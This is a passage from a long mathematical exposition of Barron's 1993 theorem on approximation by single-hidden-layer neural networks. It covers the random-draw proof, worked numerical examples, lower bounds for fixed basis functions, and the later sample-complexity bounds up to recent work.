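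For cos πx, the variance of one draw, averaged over x, is exactly 2.5, so n draws have an expected squared error of 2.5/n, or 0.625 with four units. The table compares two possible sets of four draws. In the first, the steps lie at 1/3 and 2/3 on both sides of zero. In the second, all four lie at 1/2 on the right. Each step lowers the output by 1.

| x | cos πx | Steps on both sides | Steps all on the right |
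|---|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | −0.95 | −1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.6 | −0.31 | 0 | −3 |
| 0.9 | −0.95 | −1 | −3 |

The squared errors are about 0.06 and 2.2. With an average of 0.625, some draws can be very bad, but they can't all be bad.

With 100 units the expected error is 0.025, and the theorem's bound is 0.39. Both are large for a problem with one input, where the steps can be spaced evenly. Barron notes that evenly spaced steps achieve an error of (rC_f/n)², which is about 0.001 here. Random placement wastes units because some steps land close together and leave gaps elsewhere. With many inputs, careful placement helps much less.

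### The draw requires the target

Step 4 proves that a good network exists but does not give a learner a way to find it. The distribution of the random steps depends on |f̂(ω)| and θ(ω), which together determine f. Someone who already knew the Fourier transform and could sample from this distribution could build the network. At least half of all draws have a squared error no more than twice the average, so a few attempts would almost certainly produce an acceptable network. A learner with N examples knows f only at N points, possibly with noise, and cannot sample from this distribution. Estimating f̂ on a grid with 10 frequencies along each axis would require 10^d estimates, which brings back the curse of dimensionality.

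Choosing some other distribution in advance and fitting only the output weights does not help either. The units would then be fixed basis functions, and the same paper proves a lower bound for these that is far worse than 1/n when d is large. The 1/n rate depends on choosing the units to suit the target.

Barron acknowledges this limit. He writes that no known algorithm had been proven to produce accurate estimates for this class in polynomial time, and that the result avoids the curse of dimensionality "in terms of the accuracy of approximation but not in ...". That was a fair description in 1993, and the proof of the bound does not provide such an algorithm. Even so, random draws remain a standard method of proof. *Barron Approximation and locally optimal weight densities for shallow neural networks* (2026) still uses them and also analyzes the densities from which to draw the weights.

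### A Gaussian with 100 inputs

For f(x) = exp(−|x|²/2), a bell-shaped bump in d dimensions, the Fourier transform is

f̂(ω) = (2π)^(−d/2) exp(−|ω|²/2).

This is also the probability density of a vector of d independent standard normal variables, so C_f is the average length of such a vector. The average of |ω|² is d, since each of the d entries contributes 1. An average length is at most the square root of the average squared length, so C_f ≤ √d.

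With d = 100 and r = 1, C_f is at most 10 and the bound is (2 × 1 × 10)²/n = 400/n. A network with 40,000 units, or 4,080,001 parameters, can therefore achieve a squared error of at most 0.01. A lookup table with 10 cells per axis would have 10¹⁰⁰ entries, so the network escapes the curse of dimensionality by a wide margin.

The bound is much less informative about this particular function. On the unit ball, the bump falls only from 1 at the centre to exp(−½) ≈ 0.607 at the surface. The constant 0.803 is therefore never off by more than 0.197, and its squared error is below 0.04 for every input distribution. A network with no units can produce this constant, and the theorem guarantees a smaller error only once n exceeds about 10,000.

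The comparison is even worse for some distributions. If the inputs are spread evenly through the ball, nearly all of them lie close to the surface, because the ball of radius 0.9 has only 0.9¹⁰⁰ of the volume, or about one part in 40,000. The bump is almost constant over this distribution, and the best constant approximates it with a squared error of about 0.000035. The bound does not fall below that until n passes 11 million. The theorem is true for all these values of n, but anyone who used it to choose the size of the network would be badly misled.

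Much of the slack comes from treating each wave separately. The bump's slope never exceeds 0.61, but C_f is almost 10. Frequencies drawn from Λ typically have length about 10 and point in all directions, and away from the centre the waves largely cancel one another. Step 2 builds every wave at its full height and adds up all the weights, so it counts oscillations that are absent from the sum of the waves.

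A note that Barron added in proof reduces the bound by a factor of four. Subtracting ½ from a sigmoid that runs from 0 to 1 makes it run from −½ to ½. The networks are the same apart from a change in c₀, but the maximum size of each random term is halved, so the maximum of its square is quartered. The bound becomes (rC_f)²/n, or 100/n for the Gaussian, so 10,000 units guarantee an error of 0.01. The bound now falls below the error of the best constant at about 2,600 units instead of 10,000.

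The bound also depends on the shape of the domain. A cube that runs from −1 to 1 along each of 100 axes fits inside a ball only if the radius is at least √100 = 10, which makes the original bound for the Gaussian 40,000/n. Barron lowers the bound by replacing r|ω| in the proof with the largest value that |ω · x| takes on the domain. For the cube, this is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of ω, which averages about 80 for the Gaussian, and the bound falls to about 25,500/n. It is still large because the theorem covers input distributions concentrated in the cube's corners, which are far from the center in high dimensions.

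The number of inputs is not what makes the Gaussian expensive. Barron extends the theorem to inputs that are whole signals x(t) for t between 0 and 1, in effect infinitely many inputs, and considers the target

f(x) = exp(−½ ∫∫ x(s) x(t) R(s, t) ds dt),

where R is the covariance function of a random signal whose variance is 1 at every time. The Fourier distribution of f is the distribution of that random signal. Its average squared length is the integral of the variance over the unit interval, which is 1, so C_f ≤ 1 and the original bound on the unit ball is 4/n. An error of 0.01 takes 400 units. For the 100-input Gaussian every input adds 1 to the average squared frequency, whereas here the total is 1 for all the inputs together.

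### Jones's result for waves

Barron's paper grew out of work by Lee Jones. *The Finite Neuron Method and Convergence Analysis* (2020) credits Jones with what appears to be the first estimate of how fast a neural network's approximation error falls. Jones proved in *A Simple Lemma on Greedy Approximation in Hilbert Space and Convergence Rates* (1992) that the unsquared error falls as 1/√n for neural networks and for projection pursuit regression, a statistical method that also adds up functions of single weighted sums but fits each function's shape to the data instead of fixing an activation function beforehand. Jones's proof adds the terms one at a time, whereas Maurey's argument draws them all at once.

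When the units are waves, Jones's result requires A = ∫ |f̂(ω)| dω to be finite. Step 1 is then almost the whole proof. The target is A times an average of cosines, and drawing n of them gives a squared error of at most A²/n. Compared with C_f, A gives less weight to high frequencies and more to low ones. For cos qx, A is 1 for every q, while C_f is q. Zhao uses such cosines to show how the Barron constant grows with frequency, but warns against concluding that a single-hidden-layer network cannot approximate a fast wave. Such a wave is a simple function of one weighted sum, so a wave unit computes it exactly, but a network of sigmoids has to build each rise and fall separately.

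Barron says he studied sigmoids because people commonly used them, and concedes that waves are at least as well suited to a class of functions defined by waves. He and Jones had noticed together that Jones's theorem would apply to sigmoidal networks if the target, minus a constant, was a limit of convex combinations of bounded multiples of units. Steps 1 to 3 prove that this condition holds. Richard Dudley pointed Barron to an earlier source for the random-draw argument in step 4, notes from a 1980–81 seminar in which Gilles Pisier attributes it to Bernard Maurey. Kai-Yeung Siu and Jehoshua Bruck independently used a similar probabilistic argument for functions of yes-or-no inputs.

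### Limits on the input weights

The theorem limits the output weights but not the input weights. The steepness λ in step 3 can be arbitrarily large, so, as Petersen and Zech note, the range of input weights is unbounded even for a fixed number of units. Barron objects that an algorithm would have to search an infinite domain, and that very steep units produce very large gradients, which cause computational difficulties.

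A second theorem in the paper limits the steepness. Write each unit as φ(τ(a · x + b)), where |a · x| ≤ 1 everywhere on the ball, |b| ≤ 1, and τ is the largest steepness allowed. If φ takes values between 0 and 1, some network with n such units has a root-mean-square error of at most

2rC_f (1/√n + δ_τ),

where δ_τ measures how far the steepest permitted sigmoid is from a true step. The proof repeats step 2 with sigmoids of steepness τ in place of the steps. Near its own centre a sigmoid may be badly wrong, but only a narrow band of inputs lies there, and a fine staircase gives each unit little weight. Farther away, the sigmoid has almost reached 0 or 1.

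For the logistic sigmoid with steepness τ, δ_τ is at most (1 + 2 ln τ)/τ. A steepness of √n ln n is enough to keep δ_τ comparable to 1/√n, so the squared error is still of order 1/n. With 10,000 units, that steepness is about 921 and δ_τ is at most 0.016, compared with 1/√n = 0.01. The bound on the squared error is then nearly seven times what it would be with unlimited steepness, but every input weight and bias lies in a known range. The standard calculations of how many examples a network needs depend on such a range, because they involve counting the essentially different networks that the parameters can produce.

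## 1993: why fixed basis functions do worse, and when Barron's constant is large

Traditional approximation methods choose a list of functions h₁, …, hₙ, such as polynomials, splines or waves of given frequencies, and fit only the coefficients in c₁h₁ + … + cₙhₙ. These are called fixed basis functions because the list stays the same for every target. The coefficients are easy to fit because the training error is a convex function of them. Random features, kernel methods and networks whose input weights and biases are frozen in advance all work this way. In the last part of the 1993 paper, Barron proves that, for targets in the Barron class with three or more inputs, no such list can match the rate of a network that adjusts its units to the target.

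### A lower bound for every fixed basis

Let the inputs be spread evenly over the unit cube, where each runs from 0 to 1. As in the upper bound for a cube, measure a frequency by |ω|₁, the sum of the absolute values of its entries. Let C be the largest constant, measured this way, that the class allows. Barron proves that for any n fixed basis functions, the class contains a target for which every choice of coefficients leaves a squared error of at least

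κ² (C/d)² n^(−2/d),

where κ is a universal constant. (The 1994 paper restates this with C/d in place of its square, but the 1993 theorem bounds the unsquared error, and squaring it gives the formula above.)

The theorem is a bound on the Kolmogorov n-width of the class,

Wₙ = inf over h₁, …, hₙ of sup over f of min over c₁, …, cₙ of ‖f − (c₁h₁ + … + cₙhₙ)‖,

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the squared error. The order of the three operations matters. Someone picks the list, an opponent picks the worst target in the class for that list, and only then do the coefficients adapt. If the target came first, one could put f itself on the list and have no error at all. With a network, the target does come first, and the units follow. *Neural Network Approximation* describes the width as the best performance possible with linear spaces of dimension n, so a lower bound on it applies even to bases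 that nobody has thought of yet.

### Why n dimensions cannot cover 2n waves

The key lemma concerns orthonormal functions. The square of each function has an average of 1, and the product of any two different functions has an average of 0, so they behave like perpendicular vectors of length 1. The lemma says that, given 2n orthonormal functions and any n-dimensional space, at least one of the functions is at a squared distance of ½ or more from the space.

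For n = 1, consider a line through the origin of the plane, at an angle θ to the horizontal axis. Its squared distances from the tips of the unit vectors along the two axes are sin²θ and cos²θ. These add up to 1, so the larger is at least ½, and a line at 45 degrees attains that minimum.

The general proof is the same calculation. Let e₁, …, e₂ₙ be the orthonormal functions, let g₁, …, gₙ be an orthonormal basis of the n-dimensional space, and write ⟨e, g⟩ for the average of the product of e and g. The projection of eⱼ onto the space has squared length

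⟨eⱼ, g₁⟩² + … + ⟨eⱼ, gₙ⟩².

We now sum this over all 2n values of j. For each gᵢ, the sum of ⟨eⱼ, gᵢ⟩² over j is at most the squared length of gᵢ, which is 1, so the total is at most n. The average squared length of the 2n projections is therefore at most ½, so at least one projection has squared length at most ½. By Pythagoras, the squared distance from that eⱼ to the space is 1 minus the squared length of its projection, so it is at least ½.

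Barron applies the lemma to the waves cos(2πk · x), where k is a list of d whole numbers, none of them negative. On the unit cube the product of any two averages to zero. Each has an average square of ½ (except the constant wave, k = 0), so the squared distance in the lemma becomes ¼. A wave of height A has constant 2πA|k|₁, so the class contains this wave at height C/(2π|k|₁). If at least 2n of the waves have |k|₁ ≤ m, then for any n fixed basis functions one of these waves leaves a squared error of at least

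¼ (C/(2πm))² = (C/(4πm))².

What remains is to count the waves. The number with |k|₁ ≤ m is the binomial coefficient (m + d)!/(m! d!), which grows very quickly with m when d is large:

| Sum of the entries of k is at most | 1 input | 2 inputs | 20 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 21 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 231 |
| 4 | 5 | 15 | 10,626 |
| 8 | 9 | 45 | 3,108,105 |

There are at least (m/d)^d such waves, so an m of about d(2n)^(1/d) is enough for 2n of them. Substituting this m gives the (C/d)² n^(−2/d) in the theorem.

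Any of these waves might be the target, so the same fixed basis has to approximate all of them. A network only has to approximate the actual target, which it can do by aligning its units' weight vectors with that wave's k.

### The comparison with 20 inputs

With 20 inputs, halving the error that Barron's theorem guarantees for a network takes twice as many units, but halving the lower bound for fixed basis functions takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as many functions. A tenfold reduction takes 10 times as many units for the network's bound and ten billion times as many functions for the fixed-basis bound. This contrast disappears with one or two inputs, because the fixed-basis bound, proportional to n^(−2/d), then falls at least as fast as the network's 1/n.

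These are comparisons of rates, and the constant in the lower bound is tiny. Barron guarantees only that κ is at least 1/(8πe^(π−1)), or about 0.005, and the formula squares it. On the unit cube, the improved upper bound for networks is C²/(4n). With 20 inputs, the lower bound for fixed basis functions does not exceed this until n reaches about 25 million, so the theorem as stated doesn't prove any advantage for smaller networks. *How Powerful are Shallow Neural Networks with Bandlimited Random Weights?* (2020) also criticizes the lower bound as being of little practical use, because for a fixed C it goes to 0 as the number of inputs grows.

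That is a fair criticism of the formula, but the proof gives a stronger bound. Most of the slack comes from estimating the binomial coefficient, which we can compute exactly for a particular d. With 20 inputs, 84,672,315 waves have |k|₁ ≤ 11, so any 42 million fixed basis functions leave a squared error of at least (C/(44π))² ≈ 0.000052 C² for some target in the class. A network with 5,000 units (110,001 parameters) can achieve a squared error of 0.00005 C² for every target in the class. The width also does not vanish as d grows. Once d is at least 2n, there are 2n waves with |k|₁ = 1, and the worst squared error is at least (C/(4π))².

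Later work strengthened the contrast for a somewhat larger class, the mixtures of step units whose total output weight is bounded. *Sharp Lower Bounds on the Approximation Rate of Shallow Neural Networks* (2021) credits Barron with the best previous lower bound for this class, n^(−1/d) for the unsquared error. Siegel and Xu (2021), in *Sharp Bounds on the Approximation Rates, Metric Entropy, and n-widths*, determined the exact rate, n^(−1/(2d)). The squared error of the best fixed basis therefore falls as n^(−1/d). With 20 inputs, halving the squared error takes about a million times as many basis functions.

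### How the dimension can return through C_f

According to Barron, C_f can grow exponentially in d because it is an integral over d dimensions. If C_f is 2^d, the bound requires a number of units proportional to 4^d. Fixed basis functions can do even worse, because solving the lower bound for n gives a number proportional to C^d, which is 2^(d²) when C = 2^d. The network still has the better rate, but neither method is usable when the constant is this large.

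The paper works out the constant for many kinds of function:

| Target | Barron constant |
|---|---|
| Ridge function, g(a · x) with a of length 1 | That of g, for any d |
| Gaussian bump | At most √d |
| Comparison of two d-bit whole numbers | At most 2πd(d + 1) |
| Decision tree with T nodes on d yes-or-no inputs | At most πdT |
| Function with enough continuous derivatives | Finite on any bounded set, but possibly exponential in d |
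| Most radial functions | Exponential in d |
| Many products of d one-variable functions | Exponential in d |

A ridge function g(a·x) varies only in the direction a, so all its frequencies are multiples of a and the d-dimensional integral for C_f reduces to a one-dimensional one. The Gaussian is one of the positive definite functions, which are made up of waves that have positive amplitudes and all peak at x = 0. For these functions, C_f is at most the square root of −f(0)∇²f(0), where ∇²f is the sum of the d second derivatives. This bound depends only on the function's behavior at x = 0, and since the sum has d terms, growth of order √d is plausible for the whole family.

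For functions with many derivatives, the guarantee is much weaker. Barron proves that C_f is finite on every bounded set if all partial derivatives of order s are continuous, where s is d/2, rounded down, plus 2. The proof splits |ω||f̂(ω)| into two factors and applies the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The square of the first factor, (1 + |ω|^(2s−2))^(−1/2), has a finite integral because 2s − 2 is greater than d. The integral of the second factor's square is a sum over all the partial derivatives of order s, plus lower-order terms. With 20 inputs, s is 12 and there are 141,120,525 such derivatives. Even if each contributes only a moderate amount, the resulting bound on C_f can be very large.

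A radial function depends only on the distance |x| from the origin. Its Fourier transform is also radial, and in polar coordinates the integral for C_f contains the factor |ω|^d, which usually makes the integral exponentially large in d. The Gaussian is an exception because its transform falls off fast enough. Barron suggests giving the network the squares of the inputs as d additional inputs. A function of x₁² + … + x_d² is then a ridge function of the new inputs, and its constant is a one-dimensional integral again.

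### What happens to a product of d functions

Products show most clearly when the constant explodes. Let a be the total amount of all the waves in a function, ∫|f̂(ω)| dω, and let c be its Barron constant. Multiplying two waves adds their frequencies and multiplies their amounts, and the length of a sum of frequencies is at most the sum of the lengths. This gives Barron's product rule: if the two functions have totals a₁ and a₂ and constants c₁ and c₂, their product has a total of at most a₁a₂ and a constant of at most a₁c₂ + a₂c₁. Applying the rule repeatedly to d factors with the same a and c gives

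C_f ≤ d a^(d−1) c.

Everything depends on whether a is greater than 1. For the product cos x₁ × … × cos x_d, both a and c are 1, so C_f is at most d. (The true value is √d, since every frequency in the product has entries of 1 or −1.) Now replace each cosine with the first two terms of a square wave, sin x + ⅓ sin 3x, scaled so that its highest value is 1. The two terms do not peak at the same place, so their amounts add up to more than the height of the curve: a is √2, and c is about 2.12. Both products stay between −1 and 1, but the bounds on their constants are very different:

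| Inputs | Product of cosines | Product of two-term square waves |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 42 |
| 10 | 10 | 480 |
| 20 | 20 | 30,720 |
| 40 | 40 | 63 million |

The number of units needed for a given guarantee grows as the square of these numbers. Going from 10 inputs to 20 multiplies the number of units by 4 for the cosines and by 4,096 for the square waves. The rule overestimates C_f here, but C_f does grow exponentially. The amounts in the second product add up to 2^(d/2), and every frequency has length at least √d, so the constant over the whole space is at least √d × 2^(d/2), or about 4,600 for 20 inputs. Barron notes in the 1994 paper that networks with more layers may do better on some of these functions.

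### Does the bound defeat the curse of dimensionality?

Barron argues for the class on the grounds that scientists and engineers often build functions by adding, multiplying and composing simpler ones, and that C_f often stays moderate when they do. The constant of a weighted sum is at most the sum of the constants weighted by the absolute values of the weights. For composition with the exponential, if g has total a and constant c, then exp(g) has a constant of at most c eᵃ. If g is the average of cos x₁, …, cos x_d, then a and c are both at most 1, so the constant of exp(g) is at most e ≈ 2.72 for any d.

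The main objection is that restricting the class of targets removes most of the difficulty. The rate for targets with r derivatives, n^(−2r/d), becomes 1/n when r = d/2, so Barron's rate is what one would expect for targets whose required smoothness grows with d. Blanchard and Bennouna (2020), in *The Representation Power of Neural Networks*, point out that requiring a number of derivatives proportional to d removes d from the exponent, and list this among the ways of avoiding the curse of dimensionality by considerably restricting the class of functions. *Deep Network with Approximation Error Being Reciprocal of Width to Power* (2020) objects that smoothness also leaves a factor exponential in d in front of the rate, so the curse "still occurs implicitly".

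Barron had made the comparison with d/2 derivatives in the original paper. *Numerical analysis of physics-informed neural networks and related models* (2024) observes that the usual measure of smoothness sums the squares of the quantities that Barron's measure sums directly. If M waves have equal amplitudes whose squares sum to 1, each amplitude is 1/√M and their plain sum is √M. The number of waves with frequencies up to R grows as R^d, so the plain sum can grow as R^(d/2) while the sum of squares stays at 1. An extra d/2 derivatives make the amplitudes fall fast enough with frequency to offset this growth.

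But the objection treats a sufficient condition as if it were necessary. The function

f(x) = cos x₁ + cos(4x₁)/8 + cos(16x₁)/64 + …

has C_f = 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 with any number of inputs, and yet its slope in the x₁ direction is a jagged curve of the kind Weierstrass discovered, which has no derivative anywhere. Ma and Yang (2026), in *Minimax rates for learning spectral Barron functions by deep ReLU neural networks*, quote the general result: about 1 + d/2 derivatives, in the square-integrable sense, guarantee membership of the class, but membership guarantees only about one bounded derivative.

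The function above is rough in only one direction, and the class allows less roughness when it is the same in every direction. *Does the Barron space really defy the curse of dimensionality?* (Schavemaker, 2025) also gives a radial function with a kink at the origin, meant to show that members need not be very smooth. The example narrowly fails because its constant diverges, but making its waves fall off slightly faster would fix it. A theorem that the paper takes as a starting point shows that a radial function in the class must have about (d − 1)/2 derivatives everywhere except at the origin, which means ten derivatives with 21 inputs. A radial function with a crease along a sphere is therefore outside the class, even though a function of one variable with the same profile might need only a handful of units.

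Schavemaker then defines a new measure of smoothness, which is about (d − 1)/2 for every function in the class, and suggests that the curse of dimensionality holds after all if smoothness is measured this way. This doesn't quite match the 1/n rate, since a smoothness of (d − 1)/2 would predict a slightly slower one, and Schavemaker leaves the question open. The disagreement is largely about what to call smooth, and the number of hidden units is the same under either definition.

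Both sides are right, but about different classes of function. If all we know is that the target has one or two derivatives, Barron's theorem does not help, because most such functions have a huge or infinite C_f when d is large. *Can Shallow Neural Networks Beat the Curse of Dimensionality?* (2020) reports that in high dimensions there are functions with bounded slope that even infinitely wide ReLU networks approximate poorly unless the networks' weights are large. But if C_f grows only as a power of d, as it does for the Gaussians, the cosine products and the decision trees, so does the number of units needed for a given accuracy. For these targets, the curse of dimensionality does not apply to the size of the network.

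But a large C_f does not prove that a target needs many units. *Kolmogorov Width Decay and Poor Approximators in Machine Learning* (2020) points out that Barron's condition excludes ReLU networks, because a single ReLU has a corner and therefore an infinite constant, although one unit computes it exactly. Another example is the majority function, which outputs 1 when at least half of d yes-or-no inputs are 1. Barron notes that the coefficient sizes in its standard Fourier series have a total that grows faster than any power of d, even though a single step unit computes the function. This growth comes from how the function is extended to the rest of the cube. A smooth ridge function of x₁ + … + x_d that rises from 0 to 1 between two neighboring whole numbers agrees with majority on every yes-or-no input, and its constant on the cube grows only in proportion to d. Barron left open how to find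 the extension with the smallest constant, so in practice a calculated C_f is usually only an upper limit on that smallest constant.

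## 1994 to 2026: from the number of units to the number of training examples

Even when a good network with n units exists, a learner with N examples must still pick it out from all the other networks of that size. Barron bounded the cost of this choice in a paper for a 1991 workshop on learning theory, which appeared in full in 1994. For the n-unit network that fits the examples best, the expected squared error is at most of order

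C_f²/n + (nd/N) log N.

The first term is the approximation error from the 1993 theorem. The second bounds the estimation error and grows with the number of parameters, which is roughly nd.

The inputs lie in the cube [−1, 1]^d, so the 1994 paper defines C_f with the l1 norm |ω|₁ (the sum of the absolute values of ω's coordinates) instead of the length |ω|. This increases the constant by a factor of at most √d. The responses lie in a known interval of length b, and the learner clips the network's output to that interval, which never moves it farther from the target.

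### The cost of choosing among M networks

Suppose the learner has a finite list of M networks and the responses contain no noise. If a network on the list has true squared error r, its training error is the average of N independent numbers between 0 and b², each with mean r. By Chernoff's inequality, this average falls below r/2 with probability at most exp(−Nr/(8b²)), which is at most 1/M² if r is at least 16b² (ln M)/N. Since the list has M networks, with probability at least 1 − 1/M, every network whose true squared error is at least 16b² (ln M)/N has a training error of at least half its true squared error.

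The learner picks the network with the lowest training error. This is no higher than the training error of the best approximation on the list, which averages C_f²/n. The chosen network therefore has an expected squared error of at most roughly

2C_f²/n + 16b² (ln M)/N.

The bound depends on M only through its logarithm, because the chance that a given bad network looks good shrinks exponentially with N. Noise adds a random term to each comparison between a network and the target, but its variance is proportional to r, so it has little effect when the network is close to the target. Barron's own theorem covers noisy responses and bounds the expected squared error by γ times the sum of the approximation error and λ(ln M)/N. The learner can choose λ, and λ = 3b² gives γ = 2.5.

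A real network has continuous parameters, so Barron rounds them to a grid. The input weights are multiples of ε/d, the biases multiples of ε, and the output weights multiples of Cε/n, where C is an upper limit on C_f. Rounding then changes the network's output by at most 4νCε at any input, where ν bounds the height and slope of the sigmoid. If τ is the largest input weight allowed, the number of networks on the grid satisfies

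ln M ≤ ((d + 2)n + 1) ln(2e(1 + τ)/ε).

Each parameter adds to ln M about the logarithm of the number of values it can take, so a grid a thousand times finer adds only ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9 per parameter. Since τ and 1/ε need to grow only as fixed powers of the other quantities, ln M is of order nd log N, which gives the second term of the bound. This step depends on the limit on steepness from the 1993 paper. McCaffrey and Gallant soon showed that the learner can search the continuous parameters instead of the grid. For some classes of deeper networks, having few parameters does not mean that few examples are enough.

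### Minimizing over n

With more units the first term falls and the second rises. Setting the derivative with respect to n to zero gives

−C_f²/n² + (d/N) log N = 0, so n = C_f (N/(d log N))^(1/2).

At this n both terms equal C_f ((d/N) log N)^(1/2), and the total error is of that order.

Take C_f = 10, d = 100 and 17 million examples, with all hidden constants set to one:

| Units | C_f²/n | (nd/N) log N | Sum |
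|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.01 | 1.01 |
| 300 | 0.33 | 0.03 | 0.36 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.098 | 0.2 |
| 3,000 | 0.033 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The best size is about 1,000 units, or 102,001 parameters, so there are about 167 examples per parameter. To bring each term down to some level ε, the learner needs n = C_f²/ε units and enough examples that

N / ln N = C_f² d / ε².

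Halving both terms takes 2,000 units and about 72 million examples. Doubling the number of inputs instead, with C_f unchanged, takes about 35 million.

Setting the constants to one makes the bound look better than it is. Suppose the responses lie in an interval of length 1. With λ = 3 and γ = 2.5, the approximation term for 1,000 units is 2.5 × 0.1 = 0.25, but always predicting the middle of the interval also keeps the squared error at or below 0.25. Guaranteeing a total of 0.2 with these constants takes roughly 370 million examples instead of 17 million, not counting the additional error from rounding and limited steepness. The formula shows how the number of examples scales but gives a poor estimate of how many a particular problem needs.

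### Choosing n when C_f is unknown

The best n depends on C_f, which a learner rarely knows. Barron's solution is to add a complexity penalty to the training error. The learner considers networks of every size and minimizes

training error + λL/N,

where L is the length of a description of the network. The lengths must satisfy Σ e^(−L) ≤ 1, summed over all the networks under consideration. This is the condition for a code in which no two networks can be confused, and it also allows e^(−L) to serve as a prior probability for each network.

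For a network with n units, the description length L can be ln M for the grid of that size, plus 2 ln(1 + n) to specify n and 2 ln(1 + C) to specify a whole-number limit C on the output weights. At 1,000 units, specifying n adds 13.8 to a description length of more than a million, so choosing the size from the data barely increases L. The resulting error is still of order C_f ((d/N) log N)^(1/2), the same as if C_f had been known in advance.

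In the example above with λ = 1, one more unit adds about 100 × 16.6/17,000,000 ≈ 0.0001 to the penalty. Each additional unit lowers the approximation bound C_f²/n by about C_f²/n², which is also 0.0001 at n = 1,000. Beyond that size, another unit adds more to the penalty than it removes from the approximation error, unless the target is easier to approximate than the bound guarantees. In that case, the number of units selected using the penalty adapts to the target.

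The learner still cannot calculate the guaranteed error, however, because the penalty does not determine C_f. In practice, one would measure the chosen network's error on examples held back from training.

### The size of the weights instead of their number

Barron's second term exceeds 1 once nd is greater than N/log N, so the bound is not useful for networks with more parameters than examples, even though such networks often predict well. The number of parameters can also be a misleading measure of complexity. If we replace each unit with two copies and halve their output weights, the number of parameters roughly doubles but the function stays the same. The sum of the absolute values of the output weights also stays the same, so it is a better candidate.

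Peter Bartlett, in *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important*, proved a bound of this kind for classification, and *The sample complexity of pattern classification with neural networks* (1998) is the journal version. The labels are 1 and −1, and the sign of the network's output is its prediction. Fix a margin m > 0. With high probability, the rate of misclassification on new inputs is at most the fraction of training examples that the network gets wrong, or gets right by less than m, plus a term of order

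(A/m) √(d/N),

ignoring logarithms, where A limits the sum of the absolute output weights. The number of units does not appear. If the input weights are bounded as well, A³√(log d)/m² can replace A√d/m, so the number of inputs matters only through its logarithm.

The proof uses Maurey's random-draw argument, which Barron also used for approximation. If the output weights of a network add up to at most A, an average of k units approximates the network with a squared error of about A²/k, no matter how many units the network has. About A²/m² units are enough to distinguish outputs that differ by m. A huge network with small weights is therefore nearly as simple as a small network, which has about A²d/m² parameters.

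The theorem applies only if training produces a network that has small weights and classifies most of the examples with a clear margin. Bartlett takes this as support for weight decay and early stopping, two common techniques that keep weights small.

### From d to log d

Klusowski and Barron (2016), in *Risk Bounds for High-dimensional Ridge Function Combinations Including Neural Networks*, extended the logarithmic dependence on d to bounds on squared error. They limited |a|₁, the l1 norm of each unit's input weights, and used the random draw a second time, on the inputs. If |a|₁ ≤ 1, then a · x is a weighted average of the inputs, their negatives and zero, and drawing about 1/ε² of these at random approximates it to within ε. The logarithm of the number of candidate weight vectors needed is then about (1/ε²) log d, compared with d log(1/ε) for an ordinary grid. With 10,000 inputs and ε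 = 0.1, these logarithms are about 900 and 23,000.

The error bound was of order ((log d)/N)^(1/3) for a fixed target norm and smooth activation functions. The exponent is smaller than Barron's ½, so this bound is better only when d is larger than about the cube root of N. E, Ma and Wu (2018), in *A Priori Estimates of the Population Risk for Two-layer Neural Networks*, recovered the exponent ½ for ReLU networks, apart from a factor of log N. They penalize the path norm, Σ |cₖ| |aₖ|₁, which multiplies each unit's output weight by the size of its input weights. Their bound has an approximation term of order 1/n and an estimation term of order √((log d)/N). Only the approximation term depends on n, so adding units never makes the bound worse, even when units far outnumber examples.

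Barron and Klusowski (2019), in *Complexity, Statistical Risk, and Metric Entropy of Deep Nets*, give a short argument for this rate, with explicit constants. Replace the responses with coin tosses, +1 or −1, and see how well the best network in the class can match them. This quantity, the Rademacher complexity, measures how easily the class can fit noise. For networks whose path norm is at most V, it is small for the following reasons:

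1. Every such network is at most V times a weighted average of units (with either sign) whose input weights have l1 norm 1. An average cannot match the tosses better than the best of its terms, so we need to consider only single units. The number of units drops out here.
2. The ReLU never increases the difference between two numbers, so passing a weighted sum through it improves the match by at most a factor of about two.
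3. The weighted sum a · x is itself an average of inputs and their negatives, so the best choice puts all its weight on a single input. That leaves 2d candidates. Each matches the tosses only by chance, to a degree of about 1/√N, and the best of 2d such matches is at most about √(2 ln(2d)/N).

If the target also has path norm at most V (possibly as a limit of networks), and the target and the networks stay between −B and B, the best-fitting network has an expected squared error of at most

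2V(σ + 4B) √(2 ln(8d)/N)

for a single hidden layer, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. With V = 10, B = 1 and no noise, an error of 0.2 takes 2.1 million examples for 100 inputs, 3.6 million for 10,000 inputs and 5.1 million for a million inputs. When V is unknown, a penalty proportional to the path norm does the same job as Barron's penalty on description length.

V differs from the Barron constant C_f. For ReLU units, V is usually shown to be finite by requiring that the integral of |ω|₁² |f̂(ω)| be finite. For the Gaussian bump with 100 inputs, this integral is about 6,400, while C_f on the cube is about 80. With the integral in place of V, hidden constants set to one and 17 million examples, V√((log d)/N) is about 3.3 and C_f√((d/N) log N) is about 0.8, so the older bound is about a quarter as large. The integral is only an upper limit on V, up to a constant factor, and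 V may be much lower. But replacing d with log d in the rate doesn't necessarily make the whole bound less dependent on d, since V can also grow with d.

E and colleagues also distinguish bounds that use the norm of the target from bounds that use the norm of the trained network. Bounds that use the trained network's norm can be calculated after training, but they are often too large to be useful. E and colleagues cite calculations for real single-hidden-layer networks in which even the best such bound was on the order of 100,000. Bounds that use the target's norm can be small, but they hold only for a learner that minimizes the penalized error.

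They also trained networks on a target that was a single ReLU unit and estimated how fast the error fell with N. With 10, 100 and 1,000 inputs, the networks' error fell roughly as N to the power −1.18, −1.23 and −1.02. For a kernel method, which fits only the coefficients of functions chosen in advance, the powers were −0.50, −0.35 and −0.14. The networks' error fell faster than the guaranteed rate of N^(−1/2), which is unsurprising because one unit can represent the target exactly. For the same reason, the experiment is weak evidence about targets that require many units.

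### Why the exponent cannot be much better than ½

Klusowski and Barron (2017), in *Minimax Lower Bounds for Ridge Combinations Including Neural Nets*, proved that when d is large, no learning method can do much better over the whole class than choosing the best-fitting network. The proof makes the target one of many similar functions that are hard to tell apart using the data.

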